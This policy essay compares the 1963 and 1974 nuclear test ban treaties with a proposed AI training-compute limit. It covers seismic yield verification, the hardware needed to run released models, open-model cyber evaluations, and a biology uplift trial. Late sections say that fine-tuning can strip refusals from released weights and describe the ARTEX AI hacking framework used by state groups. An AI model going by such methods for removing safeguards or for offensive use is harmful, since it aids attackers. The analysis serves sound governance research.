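According to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States wanted a limited number of on-site inspections each year to deter or detect violations. The Soviet Union claimed that each country's own instruments were enough. The two sides then bargained over the number of inspections.

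| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted in the Soviet Union | Inspections the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No number offered |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, with 5 authorised privately | 2 or 3 |

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The private American position was then only two inspections a year higher than his. Burr and Montford doubt that closing this gap would have produced a treaty, because the two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work.

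According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev thought more than three inspections would be "tantamount to spying". He had some reason to think so, since President Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying.

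Kennedy also faced opposition at home. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States would be safer with a ban than without one, even if inspectors could miss some tests. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff were unconvinced, and conservative senators wanted much stricter inspections. Richards and Zavales think the Senate might well have rejected a comprehensive ban even if the Soviet Union had accepted the number of inspections the United States wanted.

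In the spring of 1960, the governments had already largely agreed to ban underground tests that produced a seismic signal of magnitude 4.75 or more, but the talks stalled after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to a yield of about 20 kilotons. It later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site and 2.5 at the main Soviet site, because the rock was different. The limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union as for the United States. Negotiators who limit training computation because they cannot measure danger directly could make a similar mistake.

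On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Leaving them out removed the need for inspections on Soviet territory, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks. The treaty does not mention verification, and each country would rely on its own aircraft, satellites and seismic stations. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

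### Testing after the treaty

The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and continued such tests until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The table takes its counts from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*. These counts include the two bombs dropped on Japan and group the few underwater tests with the atmospheric ones.

| Country | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, after 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Underground, after 1963 |
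|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 461 | 69 | 141 | 1,387 |

Fallout fell sharply. *Effects of Radioactive Fallout due to Atmospheric Nuclear Testing*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, dates its peak to 1963. The ministry's *Changes in Tritium in Radioactive Fallout over Time* reports that the average person's yearly dose from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, fell from a peak of 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 to 0.01 by 1999. Tritium loses half its radioactivity about every twelve years, so the dose could keep falling only if countries added little more.

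The treaty prohibited any explosion that spread debris beyond the testing country's borders, but the National Security Archive (2013) found that American and Soviet underground tests sometimes did this. Both governments avoided public criticism over the possible breaches. The leaks did not undo the treaty's health benefit, because a contained underground test releases negligible fallout compared with one in the atmosphere, as the United Nations notes.

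The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Countries conducted almost ten times as many underground tests after 1963 as before, and the United States and the Soviet Union conducted 85% of them. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) describes how testing let governments prove new warhead designs and build increasingly sophisticated weapons. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development.

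American leaders had agreed to this in advance. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: an extensive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, better monitoring and the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly. Keeping ships, aircraft and staff ready for atmospheric tests cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended the readiness programme in 1993. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, thought the president had paid "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament" to win the Chiefs' support.

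### Whether the partial ban delayed a full one

Defenders of the treaty can say that it banned what governments could verify and prepared the ground for later agreements. Seismologists studied the underground tests that followed and found that shallow earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions of similar size. Measuring this difference proved a far more reliable way to tell the two apart than looking at the first movement of the ground. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963.

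The treaty was only partly responsible for the improvement in monitoring. The American government began funding a large research programme around 1960, when it still hoped for a comprehensive ban. The programme equipped about 125 stations around the world with standard instruments. It would probably have improved monitoring under a full ban too, although scientists would have had fewer explosions to study.

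The treaty's critics think it removed the public pressure for a full ban by taking testing out of sight. The timing fits, since governments took almost thirty years to conclude a comprehensive treaty after monitoring became good enough that verification was no longer a convincing reason to delay. American officials were still pressing for one in July 1978, when, according to the National Security Archive, the secretary of state told President Carter that it was central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1988 six countries proposed turning the 1963 treaty into a comprehensive ban. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that any amendment needs the approval of all three original parties, so each of them could block the change.

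It is harder to show that lost public pressure caused the delay. Burr and Montford say that the treaty eased worldwide anxiety about fallout, but even at its height that anxiety had not produced a full ban. The Joint Chiefs' conditions are better evidence. The armed forces insisted on continued underground testing in return for supporting the partial treaty, and that testing gave the weapons laboratories a programme to defend.

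The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its monitoring network has 170 seismic stations, the same number that the Geneva scientists had proposed in 1958. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear facilities have ratified it. As of October 2025, nine had not done so, according to the Arms Control Association, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. No country was known to have tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in 2017. But the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations on the new treaty began. The end of the Cold War probably did more than any treaty to stop their testing.

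On this evidence, the partial ban was worth having. The realistic alternative in July 1963 was no treaty, and France and China's 69 later tests added far less fallout than an unrestricted superpower race would have. The treaty was much less successful as a step towards a full ban. The parties set no date for reconsidering underground tests, so nothing obliged them to return to them when seismology improved.

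### What carries over to AI

The 1963 treaty was effective against fallout because the tests it permitted produced little. Those tests were still useful to weapons designers, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race. A threshold agreement on AI could have similarly mixed results, depending on how much of the danger comes from large training runs.

A permitted activity can also grow once a treaty bans the alternative. Countries had carried out 141 underground tests by the end of 1963, 107 of them in the previous two years, and then carried out another 1,387. A government that estimates the residual risk of an AI agreement from how people use small models when it signs could be badly wrong a decade later. A fixed date for reviewing the exemption would help, especially if verification methods were improving.

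The exemption for underground tests was much easier to tolerate than one for small-scale AI use would be. Only eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons, mostly at a few well-known sites. Other countries could also detect their larger tests. Seismic stations in several countries recorded the first Soviet underground explosion in October 1961, and in February 1962 the United States publicly announced another within hours. Small or muffled tests might have escaped notice. Nobody has a comparable way to count the people running an open-weight model on their own machines, or to learn what they are using it for.

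The governments that signed the 1963 treaty carried out most of the tests it permitted. They could later limit those tests by agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1974 with a cap of 150 kilotons, or stop testing. The number of tests worldwide fell from 28 in 1989 to one in 1993 after a handful of governments changed their policies. A few governments could not end small-scale AI use this way, because a very large number of private people decide for themselves whether to use it. Each state would have to pass laws against its own citizens' use of models and find some way to enforce them.

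Countries outside an AI treaty could also matter more than those outside the test ban did. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere, which slowed the decline in fallout but did not prevent it. A single country outside an AI treaty could defeat its purpose by building a superintelligence.

The comparison is weaker still because AI models can be copied. An underground explosion destroys the device, and the next test needs another bomb and another shaft. A government can share weapon designs, as Eisenhower agreed to do when Britain asked in 1958, but the other country still has to obtain the nuclear material and build the weapon. Anyone who copies a released AI model gets the finished product, so one developer's decision to publish can lead to millions of uses that no later treaty could reverse. Governments have their best chance to prevent those uses before publication, when they have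 only one developer to deal with.

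## The 1974 test ban, which set a limit of 150 kilotons

The 1963 treaty let countries test nuclear weapons of any size underground. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these tests to 150 kilotons. The 1974 treaty is the closest precedent for a limit on training computation, because it prohibited an activity above a stated size and permitted it below that size.

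President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Starting on 31 March 1976, it was to ban underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, largely because many in Washington doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime.

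### Why 150 kilotons

In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev (2007) recalls that the two delegations wrote the text in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a quota of large tests, including one or two above a megaton (1,000 kilotons) and three or four of 500 kilotons. The Soviet delegation gave up on the idea because a quota would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and because a treaty that allowed megaton tests would have been hard to defend in public.

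A former deputy of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, later described how the leaders chose the limit. The American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought that was too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. At the summit Nixon proposed 150, and Brezhnev accepted over Gromyko's objections. The deputy's account does not connect the number to what seismologists could measure. Timerbaev was not present and heard the story ten years later, but he considers it fairly reliable.

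The limit was easier to accept because both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads. They also delayed its start by 20 months. In that time the Soviet Union tested several devices of 500 kilotons or more in the Arctic, according to *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* by the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes (1991).

### What the limit stopped and what it permitted

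The treaty ended very large underground tests. Between 1969 and 1973, the Soviet Union conducted 18 tests above 150 kilotons, according to official data that Timerbaev cites, and the United States conducted seven, according to press reports.

The ban did much less to restrain weapons development. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, found in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the test bans had neither reduced the number of tests nor prevented new types of warheads. The 1974 treaty limited only testing, so a country could still build and keep larger weapons. Designers could also test a large weapon at reduced yield. Sykes quotes a 1985 study in which Ray Kidder attributed many American tests near 150 kilotons partly to this practice.

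Nuclear explosions for civilian purposes needed a separate treaty. The Soviet Union conducted 124 of them between 1965 and 1988, for jobs such as creating underground gas stores. A device that digs a canal is essentially the same as a weapon, so a government could test a new weapon design in a civilian explosion. After 18 months of talks, the two countries applied the 150-kiloton limit to these explosions too. They could set off several charges together with a total yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeded 150, observers from the other side could attend and check that each charge stayed within the limit.

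The negotiators never found a technical way to tell a civilian explosion from a weapons test, so they went by location and counted any explosion at a weapons test site as a weapons test. An AI treaty with exceptions for large medical or scientific models would have a similar problem.

### Estimating yield from seismic waves

Under the 1974 treaty each country would monitor the other from a distance, mainly with seismic stations. These measured how far the ground moved and how long each wave lasted. Seismologists corrected the result for distance and averaged the readings from many stations to get the explosion's magnitude, m. They then estimated its yield in kilotons, Y, from a formula:

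m = a + b log Y

The logarithm is to base 10. The number b describes how quickly magnitude rises with yield, and a depends largely on the rock at the test site and beneath it. Seismologists find both by comparing the magnitudes of past explosions with their known yields. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published values for the main Soviet and American test sites:

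- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so an explosion at Semipalatinsk exactly at the 150-kiloton limit should have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An American analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would calculate the logarithm of the yield as (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67. That corresponds to 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

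| True yield at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude | Yield according to the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 38 kilotons |
| 50 kilotons | 5.72 | 169 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | 321 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 467 kilotons |

The error arises because the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves strongly. For the same reason, if Soviet analysts had applied their own formula to a 150-kiloton test in Nevada, they would have estimated only about 44 kilotons.

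American analysts could correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from each Soviet magnitude. The Office of Technology Assessment put the right amount at about 0.3 to 0.4. With these two formulas, subtracting 0.4 gives the correct yield of 150 kilotons, but subtracting 0.3 gives 199. A difference of 0.1 in the correction could therefore lead an analyst to accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit by a third.

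The American government kept its own formula secret and had little Soviet data to check it against. It raised the correction several times as evidence accumulated. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period, notes that tests near 150 kilotons were easy to detect and identify as explosions, but describes estimating their yield as "remarkably contentious".

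### Measurement error and accidental breaches

In the 1980s American officials said their estimates of a test's yield were accurate to within a factor of two. If they estimated a test at 150 kilotons, there was a 95% chance that the true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials told the Senate that such a test might therefore have been twice the legal limit.

The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading, because it suggested that the Soviet Union could safely test at 300 kilotons. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would register as 150 or less was below 1 in 40. The chance that two such tests in a row would both do so was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was about 1 in 64,000. The errors were as likely to make a test look larger as smaller, so a country that cheated by aiming for 300 kilotons might find that the other side had measured 450.

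This reassurance applies only to random errors, which vary from test to test. A systematic error, such as the wrong correction for geology, affects every test the same way. If the United States had lowered its yield estimates too much, the Soviet Union could have exceeded the limit repeatedly, provided it knew about the mistake. The remedy was calibration, in which both sides measure an explosion of known yield at the site and adjust the formula to fit.

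Random error is easier to reduce, because analysts can combine estimates from several kinds of seismic wave. If three independent methods each have an uncertainty of a factor of two, their average has an uncertainty of a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Most seismologists thought that new methods could already achieve a factor of 1.5 for large Soviet tests, and that calibration would reduce it to 1.3.

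Designers also could not predict exactly how powerful a new device would be. The two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations about them. The agreement did not define "slight". The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to a speed limit, which police enforce with some allowance for inaccurate instruments. It suggested that, by that standard, an estimate would have to reach about 180 or 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation was likely.

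### The accusations of cheating

At first, the two governments raised their suspicions privately. Between 1976 and early 1985 the United States sent the Soviet Union 13 inquiries about tests that might have been too large, and the Soviet Union sent eight, according to a document that Timerbaev kept.

The Heritage Foundation, in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, objected that the Carter administration had introduced a correction for geology in 1977 that lowered its estimates of some Soviet tests from about 300 kilotons to within the limit. The foundation saw the correction as a way to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

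The treaty's critics also pointed out that the largest explosions at the main Soviet site became noticeably bigger about two years after the limit took effect. If the Soviet Union had been testing right up to the limit until then, they argued, the later tests must have exceeded it.

Evernden and Marsh (1987) replied in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that the accusations came from failing to account properly for the differences between the two test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion the next year. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About as many American tests had estimated yields above the limit when the same method was used.

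A few high estimates were likely even if nobody cheated. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would register as slightly larger. If a country conducted 20 such tests and the uncertainty was a factor of two, there was a 92% chance that at least one would register as 225 kilotons or more. The Soviet Union may also have moved its larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan, which would explain the increase in size without cheating. Soviet officials had invited American scientists to calibrate the site, which would have helped the United States re-examine past tests and measure future ones.

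Sykes later combined two types of seismic wave to get more precise estimates. He estimated that only five of the tests at the main Soviet site between 1976 and mid-1988 exceeded 150 kilotons, with yields of 157 to 170. He considered all of them consistent with compliance, though he could not rule out an excess of 10% or less. Sykes had also advised the Office of Technology Assessment, so his findings and the office's are not fully independent. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached the same conclusion in its own statistical studies.

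The evidence therefore favours the seismologists. Small breaches remain possible, but the governments had agreed in advance to tolerate a few of those.

### Measuring each other's explosions

To improve the estimates, the original treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for each part of its test sites once the treaty was in force. The United States refused to ratify the treaty partly because its estimates were poor, and without ratification it did not receive the data. Critics also pointed out that the treaty gave no way to confirm the yields the Soviet Union would report.

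In 1974 American officials had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates as adequate for verification, but by the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for an American technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole near the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments record how quickly the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

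CORRTEX measures yield directly enough to avoid the problem of deep geology, but it requires foreign staff and equipment at the test site. The Reagan administration wanted to use it for every test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a few measurements would be enough to calibrate the site, after which distant seismic stations could measure yields equally well.

In 1988 the two countries tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. On 14 September the American team's shock-wave measurement of the Soviet explosion gave 115 kilotons and the Soviet team's gave 122, according to a *New York Times* report that Sykes cites. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, using formulas worked out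 beforehand. The close agreement supports their correction for geology, although it comes from a single explosion and the official figures were still secret in 1991.

The American test in Nevada may have exceeded the 150 kilotons that both sides had agreed on as a limit. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, later claimed that it had reached 180. Timerbaev adds that the Americans asked the Soviet side to keep quiet about it.

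The experiment helped the two governments agree on a new verification protocol, which they signed on 1 June 1990. The protocol let inspectors visit a test site before an explosion, take rock samples, examine the container that held the bomb and measure the shock wave underground. The treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test in October, so American inspectors never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

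### Tests just below the limit

Tests clustered below 150 kilotons. Sykes found that yields at the main Soviet site between 1976 and mid-1988 were concentrated around 40, 88 and 138 kilotons. He attributed the 138-kiloton group mainly to the treaty. American tests from 1980 to 1984 show a similar peak somewhat below the limit.

Soviet testing before the treaty supports his explanation. From 1970 until June 1979, the Soviet Union conducted only three tests at any site with yields between 120 and 400 kilotons. All three were in 1972 and 1973, had estimated yields of 138, 154 and 193 kilotons, and probably involved warheads for new missiles. Tests near 138 kilotons became common only once the limit applied. The groups of tests around 40 and 88 kilotons were well below the limit and presumably reflect the sizes of particular weapons.

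This clustering shows that the limit changed what the two countries did. Weapons designers also adapted by testing, at reduced power, some weapons that would have exceeded the limit at full power. An AI developer could similarly try out new methods in small training runs, but it would still have to carry out the prohibited run to obtain the larger model. A limit on training could therefore restrict large models more effectively than the limit on testing restricted large bombs, as long as smaller runs did not come to produce equally capable models.

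### Kilotons and FLOP

Supporters of a low training limit cite the 1974 treaty as evidence that rival states will accept a numerical limit, but the treaty also shows how much those states can argue over one. Seismologists estimated yield from ground motion, and yield was only a rough guide to a weapon's military value. Inspectors at a data centre might similarly estimate FLOP from electricity use, and FLOP is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

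Systematic errors could help a cheat more under an AI treaty than under the test ban. The geology of Kazakhstan made Soviet tests look larger than they were, so the uncorrected error worked against the Soviet Union. A data centre's owner knows how efficiently its software runs, and inspectors may not. If inspectors assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed when the real figure is 60%, they will underestimate the computation by a third, and a developer could exploit that in every run.

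The two sides could also calibrate their estimates of AI training by carrying out a run of known size on each kind of cluster and recording its power use and network traffic. They would have to repeat this whenever the owner changed the chips or rewrote the software, whereas the rock beneath a test site stays the same. But an AI treaty would need less allowance for accidental breaches, because a developer can count the operations during a run and stop before the limit.

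A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, so a 150-kiloton bomb was as destructive in 1990 as in 1974. The limit's military significance did change somewhat, since a more accurate missile can destroy the same target with a smaller warhead. But the limit was not obsolete when the treaty was ratified after sixteen years. A FLOP limit on AI training would have to fall repeatedly as training methods improved.

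The 1974 treaty is a discouraging precedent for lowering a limit over time, because the United States and the Soviet Union never reduced theirs from 150 kilotons. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment believed that the United States could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. It described a phased approach, in which the parties would build a monitoring network good enough for a very low limit and then reduce the limit as they gained experience. An AI treaty that needed fresh agreement for every reduction could easily remain at its original limit too.

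In July 1985, a seismic station in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. The United States knew about every test large enough to approach the 150-kiloton limit, and the argument was only about how large they were. A training run produces no comparable signal that would let outsiders detect it, even if satellites have already found the data centre.

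The number of chips in a known cluster limits how much it can compute, but nobody could set a similar upper bound on the yield of a bomb buried in a foreign test site. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep to their limit for fourteen years without admitting inspectors because neither could hide a large explosion. Under an AI treaty, however, states would need access to each other's data centres from the start.

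## What unmonitored users can do with released models

Even if every government obeyed a threshold agreement, people could still run released models on hardware too small to require registration, which in the MIRI draft means up to sixteen H100s. Running a finished model takes far less computation than training one, so the main constraint is whether the model fits in the chips' memory.

### What fits on sixteen H100s

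Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so sixteen have 1,280 GB. A model runs at a useful speed only if all its parameters are in that memory. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 GB.

Storing a model's parameters at 8 bits doesn't necessarily make it much worse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers reproduced Z.ai's published scores with this version, which Z.ai itself seems to offer customers.

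However, the largest open models no longer fit. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later released its weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). The table compares it with Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and with GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller Z.ai model whose size is reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

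| Open model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Fits on sixteen H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB | 160 GB | Yes, with room for several copies |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | No |

At 4 bits, Kimi K3 is only 120 GB too large for the 1,280 GB of memory in sixteen H100s. Nvidia's H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory, so sixteen H200s still count as sixteen H100-equivalents, and their 2,256 GB is enough to hold the model. Such a cluster would exceed MIRI's later limit on total memory if negotiators set it near 1,280 GB.

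One cluster can run many AI agents at once. An agent is a program in which a model plans a task and carries it out step by step, for example by writing and running code. The chips have to store a record of what each agent has read and written so far. In an efficient design such as Kimi K2.5's, this record takes about 7 GB for 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The 8-bit model leaves 280 GB free, enough for about 40 agents. A 4-bit version, which may be less accurate, would leave room for about 110.

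Computing speed would not be the constraint. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters per token, so generating each token takes about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. If each of the 40 agents wrote 20 tokens a second, the cluster would use about 0.3% of its peak speed and produce 69 million tokens a day. These figures are rough because software wastes some memory and agents keep different amounts of text.

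Agents running in different places can also work together. Ten such clusters could not easily train one model together without fast connections, but they could run 400 agents that exchange messages over the ordinary internet. The MIRI draft would require the owner to register clusters that work together, but inspectors could not enforce that rule on clusters they did not know about.

Some users need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

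### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests. GPT-5.5 is also about 8 points ahead of GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than eight months earlier. A lag in months therefore depends partly on how fast the leading models were improving.

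The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result for cyberattacks in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

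Public tests may make open models look closer to closed models than they are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI also found a larger gap on a private software test than on a public one. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on the public test, against 81% for GPT-5.5, but 42% against 78% on the private one. The gap with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also widened, though by less. The two tests involve different kinds of programming, which may explain part of the change.

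An open model has completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

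The simulated network was an easy target. The testers gave the model access to it at the start, built in a route for the attack, and included no defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 did badly on a harder task, writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The testers gave it 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and none of its exploits achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

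More recent work suggests that the cyber gap has not closed. In October 2026 Epoch AI placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. Z.ai had published the model's weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, so it was near the level closed models had reached in February 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came after that, and AISI says they brought some of the largest jumps it has measured.

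A model at that level can still be useful to an attacker. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into exploits that worked after one click, for about $1,000 each. This weakens the argument that software defenders benefit from time to prepare, because a published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is.

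Released models may later be able to do what closed models can do now. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a hardened network with no planted route for an attack. Both succeeded in every completed run. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens, about what the sixteen H100s in the example could produce in a day. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

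OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models match it after four to seven months, the lag AISI measured, anyone could download a comparable model between January and April 2027. Such a model might be too large to run on sixteen H100s. AISI also warns that the measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

### Safeguards after release

Once people run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot block their requests or close their accounts. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this easily. Modest further training is enough, and it uses far less than the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval. Governments should therefore judge a released model by what it could do without its refusals.

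Some models refuse little to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results are weak evidence that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

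OpenAI has tried to measure the worst that someone could do with its open model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned versions still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. These versions may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models of the time. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

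The comparison with o3 is less reassuring now. On Epoch AI's index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 141 and o3 scores 147. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 152 without any fine-tuning for harmful purposes. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology or hacking, but someone repeating OpenAI's experiment today could start with a model well ahead of gpt-oss.

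### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from genetic material. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

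In the trial, AI did not help more people complete the main sequence of tasks. Four people (5.2%) completed it with AI and five (6.6%) without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the completion rate to about a fifth to almost tripling it.

Results on the individual tasks suggest some benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of 0.74 to 2.62 is also consistent with no benefit.

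This is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills that the novices lacked. The models have also improved. Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so people can now download a model with general ability similar to or better than that of the models available during the trial.

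### Cyberattacks in 2026

There is much more evidence of actual misuse in hacking. In July 2026, a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a free program, saying it was for authorised tests of network security. The user states a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen at least six hacking groups use it, some working for the Chinese and North Korean states. One group aligned with China went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

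Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such programs lower the skill an attacker needs. According to an FBI notice summarised in gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026), attacks with ARTEX began by August and have hit industries from banking to healthcare. The engineer withdrew the program in October, but copies continued to spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) describes a scan that found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX control page, about 815 of which looked like separate installations.

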